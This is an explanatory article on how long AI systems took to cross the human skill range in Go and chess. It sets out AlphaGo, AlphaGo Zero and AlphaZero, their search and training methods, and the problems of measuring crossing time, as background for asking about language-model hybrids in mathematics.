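# Language-model hybrids and AlphaGo-era systems: do their crossings of the human skill range belong together?

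## The two kinds of system and how their speed is measured

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company Google DeepMind to play the board game Go, became the first program to beat a professional player on the full-sized board without a handicap. Nineteen months later, in May 2017, a later version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world. AlphaGo and its successors combined a search through possible moves with neural networks, which learn their behaviour through training instead of following hand-written rules. Since 2024, newer systems have passed through human levels of skill in mathematics by combining a language model with search, specialised training or a proof checker. Should we expect these systems to pass human experts as quickly as AlphaGo passed the professionals?

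Whether the two crossings of the human skill range belong together depends partly on how alike the two kinds of system are and partly on what "quickly" means. Nineteen months, more than thirty years and three days are all correct figures for the speed of AI in Go.

### What the systems contain

A specialist system is trained for a single task or family of games and has no general language ability. AlphaGo, for example, can choose a move in Go but can't interpret a sentence about Go. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. After the words "The capital of France is", it gives "Paris" a high probability and "cheese" almost none. By adding one piece of text after another, it can answer questions, write software or attempt a proof. Some language models are trained further to reason at length in text before they answer. A general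 reasoning model is a model of this kind that is not built for one task.

A hybrid joins a pretrained language model to explicit search, specialised training or an exact checker. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes one example, AlphaProof, as a language model coupled with the learning method of AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo. Hybrids are still in use. According to Aarhus University, the strongest current systems for mathematics are typically agent programs built around leading language models, and it gives the example of AlphaProof Nexus, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2026. The word "hybrid" has also been used more broadly. In Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go* (2016), one expert called AlphaGo the "first clear hybrid" of deep learning and algorithmic search. Under the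 narrower definition used here, AlphaGo is a specialist system because it contains no language model.

An exact checker is a program that decides, without guesswork, whether an answer is right. For mathematical proofs the usual one is Lean, a formal language with a program that checks each step. If a proof passes from "a² = b²" straight to "a = b", Lean rejects it, because a could equal −b. The reason for using a checker, according to Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, is that AI systems that rely on human data typically lack the formal verification that would guarantee a correct result. In Go the rules serve as the checker, since anyone can count the finished board and name the winner. The simplest way to use a checker is a loop in which the language model tries, receives the checker's errors and tries again,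 with no search structure imposed on it.

Both families use search, which is also where the terms "policy" and "value" come from. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves for a typical Go position and about 150 moves for a game. That makes roughly 250 to the power of 150 possible games, a 360-digit number, too many for any computer to list. A program can shrink the problem by considering fewer moves in each position or by looking fewer moves ahead.

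A policy is the part of a network that gives each possible next move or step a probability, such as 40 per cent for one corner, 25 per cent for another and almost nothing for most of the board. This reduces the number of moves the program has to consider. A value estimates how well things will turn out from the present position, such as a 70 per cent chance that Black wins, so the program can search less deeply instead of playing the game to its end. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes one network as selecting the next move and the other as predicting the winner. If the policy leaves five moves worth considering in each position and the value allows the program to stop after ten moves, the 360-digit number falls to 5¹⁰, just under ten million.

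Tree search explores the remaining options. The present position is the root, each possible move is a branch, and each reply branches again. Monte Carlo tree search, the version in AlphaGo, grows the tree a little at a time. It returns most often to the moves that have looked best so far, but also gives some attention to moves it has hardly tried. In mathematics, the branches are steps of a proof. A language model already supplies something very like a policy, since it assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text.

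In self-play, a system learns from games against itself. Two copies of a program given only the rules of noughts and crosses will at first place their marks at random. When one of them wins by chance, training makes the winning moves a little more probable, so the next games are played slightly better. The method needs no human examples, but it does need a reliable way to determine the result of each game.

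For comparing players, the games have the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two ratings gives the expected score between them. In its standard form, if one player stands d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of one half. A gap of 230 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.79, which matches the 79 per cent chance of winning that Silver and colleagues state for that gap. They equate it roughly with one amateur rank in Go. Rating differences are meaningful only within one pool of players, so a rating of 2,900 in chess can't be compared with one of 2,900 in Go. Mathematics has no scale of this kind in common use. AlphaProof's Olympiad result was given in contest points, which are a much rougher measure of differences in skill.

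### Crossing time

The human range is the span of skill in a task from a human beginner to the best human. Crossing time is the time AI takes to get from one stated point in that range to another, so it is a subtraction:

crossing time = date of the upper point − date of the lower point.

The crossing time is simple to calculate, but it depends on which skill levels mark the bottom and top of the human range. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts the lower point at the level of a human beginner, which programs had passed by 1987, and the upper point at the defeat of Ke Jie in 2017. This gives a crossing time of more than thirty years. The early date is based on informed guesses, because the first programs did not play in tournaments and so had no ratings.

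The measured time is much shorter if the lower point is set later. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* records three games from the end of 1997 between Handtalk, then the leading program, and trainee professionals from Taiwan. Each trainee gave Handtalk a handicap of eleven stones, which are free moves at the start, and it won two of the three games. That puts it at around 6 kyu, the level of a middling club player. Programs took about nineteen and a half years to get from that level to beating Ke Jie. AlphaGo beat him nineteen months after its first win over a professional.

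On the scale that computer-go.info uses, AlphaGo's nineteen months covered only about 6 per cent of the human range in Go. The scale counts one amateur grade as one handicap stone and one professional grade as a third of a stone. The professional whom AlphaGo beat in 2015 held the second professional grade, and the highest is the ninth, so the two grades are seven thirds of a stone apart. The whole range, from 30 kyu, where Grace places the beginner, to the top professional grade, is about 38 stones. The percentage is rough, because the scale assumes that a stone is worth the same at every level and because the best players may stand well above the nominal top grade. Even so, anyone who cites the nineteen months as the time AI took to pass "through the human range" in Go sets the bottom of that range far too high.

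The upper point can move too. In chess, the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. AI Impacts, a research group that compiles histories of AI progress, uses 2006 instead in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), because winning one match does not make the machine the better player overall. In 2006 the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, above both Kasparov's 2851 and the highest human rating up to 2020, 2882. With a beginner-level program in 1957 as the lower point, the crossing took 49 years by ratings and 40 by the match. The 1957 date comes from a chart without stated sources, and another chart puts a machine above beginner level around 1950.

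Grace has the same worry about Go but offers a way around it. A version of AlphaGo that DeepMind revealed in October 2017 beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. So if the May version would have won slightly more than 11 per cent of its games against Ke Jie, the October version was better than him. This inference assumes, as Elo ratings do, that strength against one opponent carries over to others, but it leaves a wide margin for error. The upper point is therefore 2017 even if the match against Ke Jie did not settle which player was stronger.

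### The field, the project and the training run

Even with both points fixed, people time different things.

Calendar time for a whole field runs from the first program at the lower point to the first program at the upper point, whoever made them, and includes any years when little happened. For Go this was thirty-odd years, which reflect effort and spending as well as the difficulty of the game. computer-go.info attributes the long rise of Go programs to several causes. A few amateurs wrote the early programs, and full-time programmers joined in growing numbers only from about 1990. Processors kept getting faster, but from about 2000 to 2006 this hardly helped, because Go programs could not turn extra computing power into better play. A new form of tree search changed that in 2006, neural networks of the kind used for images arrived late in 2014, and large companies then invested. The programs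 at an event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops. Eleven months later, AlphaGo used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors.

Calendar time for one project is the time between two results by the same team, such as AlphaGo's nineteen months. A project starts with whatever the field already has, and DeepMind's team could use tree search from 2006 and records of human games from a public server. A project's makers also choose when to show results. AlphaGo's first formal match was already against a professional, so there is no public date when it played like a beginner, and the project has no measured time for crossing the whole human range.

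The length of a training run is the time from the start of training until the system reaches a stated level. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, report that the program of that name began with random play and after three days won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol. The three days exclude the years people spent devising the method. They also depend on how many machines ran at once, so more hardware could shorten the run without helping anyone understand Go sooner.

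| What the clock measures | Start | End | Time in Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole field | Programs above human beginner level, by 1987 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, May 2017 | More than 30 years |
| One project | AlphaGo beats a professional, October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, May 2017 | 19 months |
| One training run | AlphaGo Zero plays at random | AlphaGo Zero beats the version that beat Lee Sedol | 3 days |

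A comparison is fair only within one of these measures. The 49 years for chess measure how long a research field took, while the three days for AlphaGo Zero measure how long a computer ran, so the ratio of about six thousand between them is meaningless. Measured by research time, chess took 49 years and Go took over thirty.

The same mistake is easy to make with hybrids. Google DeepMind spent weeks training AlphaProof for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Those weeks can be compared with AlphaGo Zero's days, since both are lengths of training runs, but not with AlphaGo's nineteen months. Even comparing the runs needs care, because AlphaGo Zero started from nothing, whereas AlphaProof started from a language model, and the weeks do not include that model's earlier training. AlphaProof and its companion system for geometry also took up to three days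 on some problems, while human contestants work in two sessions of four and a half hours each. The three days are the time taken to produce an answer, not the time taken to cross the human skill range.

### Reference classes

Using the game systems as a guide to the hybrids puts both in one reference class, a set of past cases used to predict a new one. Suppose a nineteen-year-old who drives very little wants to insure a red car. The insurer cannot look up her chance of a crash next year, so it looks at the records of drivers like her. Say that 10 in 100 drivers of her age crashed last year, but only 2 in 100 of those who drive as little as she does. She belongs to both groups, and also to the group of people with red cars. The insurer will probably ignore that last group because it believes that inexperience and time on the road lead to crashes and that a car's color does not.

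Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, work through a similar case from life insurance. No one is identical to the customer in every way, so the insurer must include people who differ from her to have enough cases to count. It must then decide which differences to overlook, and different decisions give different rates. A theory of how the outcome comes about can justify one choice over another, though Roth and Tolbert add that data must then support the theory. They are more hopeful about predictions about large numbers of people. When two statistical models disagree about many people, the outcomes for those people will show that at least one model is wrong, and that model can then be corrected.

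AI forecasters have far fewer cases to work with. The crossing times that AI Impacts has compiled include three years for image classification, about twenty for the video game StarCraft, over thirty for Go and around fifty for chess. Four cases are too few to identify the right class statistically, and their average would not predict anything in particular. They also have different end points. The image figure runs from an untrained human to a trained one, and the StarCraft figure stops at a high professional level.

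AlphaGo may have passed the professionals quickly because it used search, because a program can practise Go endlessly with every game scored perfectly, or because a rich company arrived late in a field that had run on little money. Which systems belong with AlphaGo depends on which explanation is right, and whether the hybrids are among them depends on how they were built and what their search contributed.

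## AlphaGo: networks trained on human games, combined with tree search

AlphaGo combined a search method from 2006 with neural networks trained on human games. Go programs had used that search for nine years without such strong networks, so their record gives a fair idea of what the networks added. It also shows how close programs had come to professional strength before AlphaGo.

### Computer Go before AlphaGo

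Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968 as part of a thesis on pattern recognition. The program estimated territory by giving stones an influence over the points around them. Grace could not establish how well it played. Programs had passed the level of a human beginner by 1987, so reaching that level took at most nineteen years.

Amateur ranks in Go run from 30 kyu, for a beginner, down to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan up to about 7 dan, with the professional ranks above these. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) puts the program Handtalk at around 6 kyu at the end of 1997 and says that programs were still generally below that level nine years later. The estimate for Handtalk may be a little generous, but even so, programs hardly improved in those nine years.

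Go was hard for programs because nobody had a good formula for judging positions. A chess program can look several moves ahead and then score the resulting positions with a formula, mostly by counting pieces. In Go every stone is worth the same, and a group of stones that looks safe may turn out to be lost twenty moves later.

In 2006 the computer scientist Rémi Coulom described a way around the problem and named it Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, the program plays the game out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and counts how often each side wins. If Black wins 620 of 1,000 of these quick games, called rollouts, the position is probably good for Black. The program needs no formula for a good position because the rules determine who won each rollout. It runs more rollouts for moves that have done well so far. Separate processors can run separate rollouts,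 which is why extra computing power began to help Go programs again.

Wu and colleagues estimate that the best programs had reached roughly 6 dan by 2015, a gain of at least eleven ranks in nine years. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), a review, calls Monte Carlo tree search the first major breakthrough in computer Go and its combination with machine learning the second.

Rollouts can misjudge a position, though, because their quickly chosen moves miss replies that a strong player would find. A position that depends on one precise reply can look won when it is lost. Playing more rollouts mostly repeats the same mistake. A program needs better moves inside the rollouts or another way to judge the position, and AlphaGo had both.

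### What the networks learned

DeepMind first trained a policy to predict human moves. The training data, Wu and colleagues report, were 28.4 million positions from KGS, a public Go server, each paired with the move that the human had played. Training showed the network a position and then adjusted its weights, the numbers inside a network that determine its output, so that the human's move became slightly more probable. In symbols,

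Δσ ∝ ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂σ,

where s is the position, a is the human's move, σ stands for the weights and p(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to that move. The finished network predicted the human's move 57 per cent of the time in positions outside its training data. The best earlier attempt had reached 44.4 per cent, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), a book that takes AlphaGo apart piece by piece.

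A network trained in this way learns what people play, including their mistakes. DeepMind therefore made a copy and let it improve through self-play. In each round the copy played 128 games against an opponent drawn at random from a pool of its own earlier versions. Training then made the moves it had played more probable after a win and less probable after a loss:

Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ,

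where ρ stands for the copy's weights and z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The rule also rewards bad moves in games that the copy won anyway. Over many games this evens out, because bad moves turn up more often in losses. Every 500 rounds the current version joined the pool.

Shaheen, Badr and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* that the improved policy won 80 per cent of its games against the original. Without search, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source Go program. Wu and colleagues report that a policy trained only on human games won 11 per cent against Pachi. The games against the original policy are the cleaner measure of what self-play added. An 80 per cent score corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points, whereas the two results against Pachi, taken at face value, would imply more than 660.

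DeepMind next trained a value network, which takes a position and returns a number between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win. The training data were 30 million positions from games that the improved policy played against itself, along with the games' results. The network therefore predicts who would win if both sides kept playing like that policy, which is a narrower question than which side has the better position. Its predictions are of little use if the policy is poor.

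Each of the 30 million positions came from a different game, because neighbouring positions in the same game differ by a single stone and share the same result. About 150,000 whole games, at roughly 200 moves each, would have supplied as many positions. But when DeepMind trained the network on whole games, the network memorised them and did not learn to judge new positions.

The last component was a fast policy for rollouts. It was much cruder than the networks and used 109,747 yes-or-no features, many of them local patterns programmers had defined by hand. Silver and colleagues report that it matched the human's move only 24 per cent of the time but chose a move about 1,500 times faster than the main policy. The speed was worth the lost accuracy because a single rollout could need a hundred moves or more.

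### How the search chose where to look

During a game AlphaGo passes through its search tree again and again. Each pass starts at the present position and follows one move after another until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. At every step it takes the move with the largest value of

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits).

Q is the average result of the passes through the move so far. P is the probability the policy gives the move. "Visits" counts the passes through that move, "total visits" counts the passes through all the moves in the position, and c is a constant that DeepMind set by experiment. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves that the policy gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks as a move gets more visits, so the choice of move depends mostly on the policy at first and mostly on the search results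 later.

Suppose c is 1 and the program can choose from three moves, A, B and C. It has made thirteen passes, and the square root of 13 is about 3.61.

| Move | P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.5 × 3.61 / 11 = 0.16 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.3 × 3.61 / 4 = 0.27 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 × 3.61 / 1 = 0.72 | 0.72 |

The next pass goes through B. The policy gives A a higher probability, but the search chooses B because it has already visited A ten times and B has scored slightly better.

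When the pass reaches a new position, AlphaGo judges it in two ways. The value network gives an estimate v, and the fast policy plays one rollout to the end, with a result z of 1 or −1. The program then mixes the two:

V = (1 − λ)v + λz.

AlphaGo used λ = 0.5, which gives the value network and the rollout equal weight. If the value network rates the position slightly bad, at −0.2, but the rollout ends in a win, V is 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.4. The program includes this result in the average of every move on the path. B's average falls from 0.55 to 0.51 and its visits rise to four. The scores are now about 0.69 for A, 0.74 for B and 0.75 for C, so the next pass tries C for the first time. After thousands of passes, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

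The P in the formula comes from the policy that imitates humans, although the self-play policy is the stronger player. DeepMind tried both, and the search worked better with the human-imitating one. The team attributed this to people considering a range of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one. That difference could affect which moves the search tries. In the worked example, if the policy had given C a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.2, C's score would have been 0.07 instead of 0.72, and the search would not have tried C for a long time. The self-play policy was still useful because the value network learned from its games.

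### How much the search added

Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo with some of its parts removed. The complete program on a single machine reached just under 3,000 Elo. *Neural Networks for Chess* gives rounded ratings of about 2,400 when the program judged positions by rollouts alone and about 2,200 when it judged them by the value network alone. The best rival program, Coulom's Crazy Stone, was rated slightly below 2,000.

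The value network was the newest idea in AlphaGo, but AlphaGo played worse with it alone than with the older rollouts alone. Using both raised its rating by at least 500 Elo points over using either one. The two seem to have made different mistakes. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports that the value network judged the whole board better in the opening, while rollouts became accurate towards the end of a game, when few moves remained.

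All of these versions used search, however, so the gaps between them do not measure how much search added. The games against Pachi allow a rough estimate. The self-play policy won 85 per cent of its games without search, which puts it about 300 Elo points above Pachi. The full program won 99 per cent while giving Pachi a handicap, which puts it about 800 points above Pachi with the handicap in place. Search, with the value network and rollouts to judge positions, therefore added at least 500 points, plus the value of the handicap. This estimate is loose because, at a win rate near 100 per cent, a few more losses would change the Elo gap a lot.

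KataGo, a later Go program, allows a better measurement because the same network can play with any amount of search. Without search, it plays like a weak professional, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Eight search passes per move add about 325 rating points and 512 passes add about 1,762, so each doubling between those settings adds roughly 240 points. At around 128 passes, KataGo becomes stronger than any human. Adding search therefore moves the program across the whole professional range without further training. These figures assume that rating gaps between versions of KataGo also hold against human opponents, which may not be true.

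Tuning the search also made AlphaGo stronger. DeepMind had first set its many parameters by hand, including the constant c and the mix between value network and rollouts. Chen and colleagues describe how the team later used a statistical model to choose settings, played 50 games with each choice and fed the results back into the model. In two rounds of development before the match with Lee Sedol, the tuned versions scored 63.2 and 64.4 per cent against their untuned counterparts, gains of 94 and 103 Elo points. With a better plan for dividing thinking time between moves, AlphaGo won 66.5 per cent of games against a version that spent a fixed thirty seconds on each move. The best settings were often far from those chosen by hand, and some worked only in combination, so changing one setting at a time would have missed them.

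Over successive versions, the tuning also gave more and more weight to the value network. DeepMind eventually dropped rollouts altogether.

### The three matches

| Date | Opponent | Standing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Fan Hui | European champion, second professional grade | 5–0 |
| March 2016 | Lee Sedol | Ninth professional grade, winner of many world titles | 4–1 |
| May 2017 | Ke Jie | Top-ranked player in the world | 3–0 |

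DeepMind played the match against Fan Hui privately in London and announced the result only in January 2016. By then, AlphaGo had won 99.8 per cent of its games against other Go programs. Its chances against the best humans were less clear, even after it beat Fan 5–0. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, told the Future of Life Institute that Fan was an excellent player but that the world champion was considerably stronger. He added that, since Fan had not won a game, he could not confidently predict that human supremacy would last much longer.

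*Neural Networks for Chess* counts ten games between AlphaGo and Fan and gives the score as 8–2, so Fan must have won two of the five games outside the formal match. Ten games are few, but 8–2 corresponds to a lead of about 240 rating points, or roughly one amateur rank. AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone, based on games between programs, was much larger, at about 1,000 points, or more than four amateur ranks. If the best rival programs were really at 6 dan, AlphaGo would have been at about 10 dan, above the level computer-go.info assigns to the top professionals. A player that strong should not lose two games in ten to a 2-dan professional, so ratings from games between programs probably exaggerate AlphaGo's strength against people.

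Five months later, in Seoul, AlphaGo won the first three games against Lee Sedol, lost the fourth and won the fifth. Wu and colleagues write that many people had thought this milestone was a decade or more away. Lee played a newer version than Fan had, with the tuned search, and Ke Jie played a still later one. The matches therefore show the program improving quickly as well as facing stronger opponents.

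### Nineteen months and more than thirty years

AI Impacts gives a span of more than thirty years for the whole field, and the nineteen months between AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Ke Jie are the last part of it.

| Date | Strength of the leading programs |
|---|---|
| 1968 | First program, strength unknown |
| By 1987 | Above a human beginner (30 kyu) |
| End of 1997 | Around 6 kyu |
| 2006 | Generally below 6 kyu |
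| 2015, before AlphaGo | Roughly 6 dan |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats a professional of the second grade |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats a professional of the ninth grade |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player |

Programs had overtaken beginners at least 28 years before Fan's match. Grace's figure includes those years and the nineteen-month figure excludes them, so both are correct.

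The table also makes the nineteen months look less unusual. Programs gained at least eleven ranks between 2006 and 2015, or about 1.2 handicap stones a year. On computer-go.info's scale, AlphaGo covered the two and a third stones from Fan's grade to the top one at about 1.5 stones a year, which is only somewhat faster. The comparison is flawed because it uses the grades of AlphaGo's opponents rather than AlphaGo's own strength, which may have been well above Fan's grade in 2015 and well above Ke's in 2017. The program ratings, however, suggest a leap of about 1,000 points over the best rival, and researchers still disagree about whether AlphaGo was a jump or the continuation of a trend.

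AlphaGo's components certainly continued earlier work. The tree search came from Coulom, who had also helped to supervise the research of Aja Huang, later a leading member of the AlphaGo team. Other groups had already trained networks to predict human moves, with less success. The human games came from a server that people had used for years. AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017) kept the tree search but learned from self-play alone, which showed that the human games were not necessary.

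## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: learning from self-play alone

The first AlphaGo used its tree search only during games. AlphaGo Zero also searched during training and learned from the results, which allowed DeepMind to drop the human games, the hand-made features and the rollouts. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

Self-play produced some of the fastest gains in skill in the history of AI. AlphaZero, for example, overtook a champion chess program in four hours. Such figures measure the length of training runs, which depended on conditions that board games meet unusually well.

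### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has one network in place of AlphaGo's separate ones. For a position s the network gives

(p, v) = f(s),

where p is the policy and v is the value. The network's weights, θ, start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. They improve through a loop that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017).

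The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 passes of tree search, which together take about 0.4 seconds. The search chooses its path in almost the same way as AlphaGo's, but evaluates each new position by v alone. Suppose the network gives three moves, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After the search, A has 320 visits, B has 1,120 and C has 160. Dividing by 1,600 gives the search probabilities, π, which are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. B overtook A because the positions that follow B looked better during the search.

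For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks each move at random with the probabilities in π, so B has a 70 per cent chance. After that it always plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the policy at the root of the tree. Without this randomness, the program might play nearly the same game thousands of times and never try a good move that its network had rated low.

At the end of the game the rules determine the winner. Each position then becomes a training example with a result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets:

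l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The term (z − v)² is the error in the value. If the network gave the position a value of 0.2 and the player won, the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If the player lost, it is 1.44.

The term −π·log p is large when the policy gives a low probability to moves that the search visited often. In the example it is 1.14, using natural logarithms. It would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the policy matched the search probabilities, so training shifts probability from A to B.

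The last term, c‖θ‖², multiplies the sum of all the squared weights by a constant, 0.0001. It keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games, which AlphaGo's value network once did.

The updated network then guides the next round of searches. Better policy and value estimates make the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to copy. To guard against bad updates, DeepMind played each new version against the best one so far for 400 games, and used the new version to generate training games only if it won more than 55 per cent.

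The loop depends on the search choosing better moves than the network would choose alone. If π were always equal to p, the policy would have nothing to learn from the search. Earlier Go programs had also learned from self-play, but without this kind of search in training. Two of them, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level. They were also much simpler in other ways, so search doesn't explain all of the difference in strength.

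DeepMind reached this loop in stages. For the match against Lee Sedol, it trained the value network on games that the full program, including search, played against itself. AlphaGo Master, a later version, used the whole loop but started from human games and kept the hand-made features and rollouts. AlphaGo Zero removed these remaining human contributions.

### Three days and forty days

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, and its two best-known results come from different runs.

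| | Three-day run | Forty-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the network | 20 blocks of layers | 40 blocks of layers |
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Opponent in the final match | Version that beat Lee Sedol | AlphaGo Master |
| Score | 100–0 | 89–11 |

AlphaGo Master beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Grace counts the 89–11 result as a win over the version that beat Ke Jie in May 2017.

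The three-day run gives a measured time for crossing nearly the whole human range, which the AlphaGo project lacked. After three hours, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. At 19 hours, its games showed an understanding of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. At 36 hours, its rating passed that of the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained for several months. The crossing therefore took about 33 hours of training, compared with more than thirty years for the field.

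The same run looks much slower when measured in games. It produced 4.9 million games, about nineteen a second. A person playing ten a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. In Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called the number of games an advance in itself.

AlphaGo Zero also learned some things in an unusual order. Beginners are taught early about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training. So a program can cross the whole human range without passing through the same stages as a human learner.

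The 100–0 score is a poor guide to how much AlphaGo Zero gained by giving up human games, because the program also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues tested the design separately by training different networks on the same games. A newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value in one network added around 600 more.

In a fairer test, DeepMind compared AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design trained on human games from the KGS server. The human-trained player was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours on the hardware used. The human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves.

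The forty-day run shows how much search still mattered after training. DeepMind rated the programs in a tournament that allowed five seconds per move.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| Version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| Version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points to the same network. That gap implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, although Elo ratings are unreliable across so large a difference. The network alone was still only 89 points below the version that beat Fan Hui, which had used search.

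Even the 2,130 points understate the contribution of search, because the network had spent forty days learning to copy the moves that search chose. A network trained without search would probably have been weaker.

### AlphaZero and its training times

AlphaZero made the method less specific to Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change how the rules apply, so AlphaGo Zero could turn one position into eight training examples. Chess doesn't allow this, since pawns move in only one direction, and AlphaZero didn't use this technique in any of its three games. It also predicted the average result instead of the chance of winning, because chess games can end in a draw. It updated one network continually, without AlphaGo Zero's 400-game test.

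DeepMind used the same method, with almost the same settings, for all three games, but trained a new network for each, so each trained program was still a specialist. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on learning in games, points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

DeepMind published two papers on AlphaZero, and they report different training times. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the first results in December 2017, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They published the final version a year later in the journal *Science*, as *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

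| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program to overtake | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol |
| Time to overtake it, 2017 | 4 hours | Under 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Time to overtake it, 2018 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 30 hours |
| Whole run, 2017 | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Whole run, 2018 | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |

Both versions generated the self-play games on 5,000 TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks. Self-play for the whole chess run took about five years of chip time. The first version used 64 newer TPUs to train the network, and the second used 16. AlphaZero needed only four TPUs to play its matches.

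Both AlphaZero runs in Go had 700,000 training steps, but the second took about nine times as long. The smaller number of training chips probably doesn't explain this, since chess and shogi took as long as before. The second run passed the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo after 74,000 steps instead of 165,000, but each step took much longer, so its crossing time was almost four times as long. The two runs used the same method and much the same hardware, and they ended at much the same strength. Against the three-day AlphaGo Zero, the first won 60 per cent of its games and the second won 61 per cent.

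### Chess, where machines had already passed people

AI Impacts counts 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, between a beginner-level chess program and a superhuman one. AlphaZero's four hours of chess training came after that period. The 1957 program had an estimated rating of 800, typical of a beginner, and may have been the first that could play a complete game, in which case programs played at beginner level as soon as they could play a full game.

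Chess programs gained about 43 points a year from that 800 in 1957 to Rybka's 2902 in 2006. By July 2020 the best program had reached 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since Rybka. The 1957 figure is doubtful and the ratings come from different pools of players, but these averages give no sign that the rate of progress changed much as programs passed the best humans.

The last part of this climb is the closest equivalent to AlphaGo's nineteen months. It is usually dated from 1988, when Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament. Deep Blue beat Kasparov nine years later, and Rybka's rating passed the best human rating about eighteen years after Larsen's loss. A chess grandmaster and a 2-dan Go professional are not exactly equivalent, but with either end date, chess programs took several times as long as Go programs to get through the top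 of the human range.

AlphaZero was introduced eleven years after Rybka. In training, it went from random play to playing better than any human in hours, but the best chess programs had already been stronger than any human for years. The new question was whether AlphaZero could beat those programs, and the answer depended partly on the match conditions.

Stockfish, its opponent, was a traditional program with a hand-made formula for judging positions. In the first match it had one minute for every move, 64 processor threads and one gigabyte of memory for storing positions already examined. *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a blog post on the result, reports widespread criticism of these conditions. A fixed minute prevents a program from saving time on obvious moves to use in critical positions. The critics also said one gigabyte was too little for so many threads. Stockfish played without its usual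 library of openings or tables of perfect endgame play.

The match in the *Science* paper was longer and answered part of this criticism.

| | First match (2017) | Second match (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
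| AlphaZero's score | 64 per cent | 57 per cent |
| Lead in Elo points | About 100 | About 52 |

AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a variant with a strong library of openings, both by a large margin. It still won when given a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. It examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so AlphaZero's network must have made its search far more selective.

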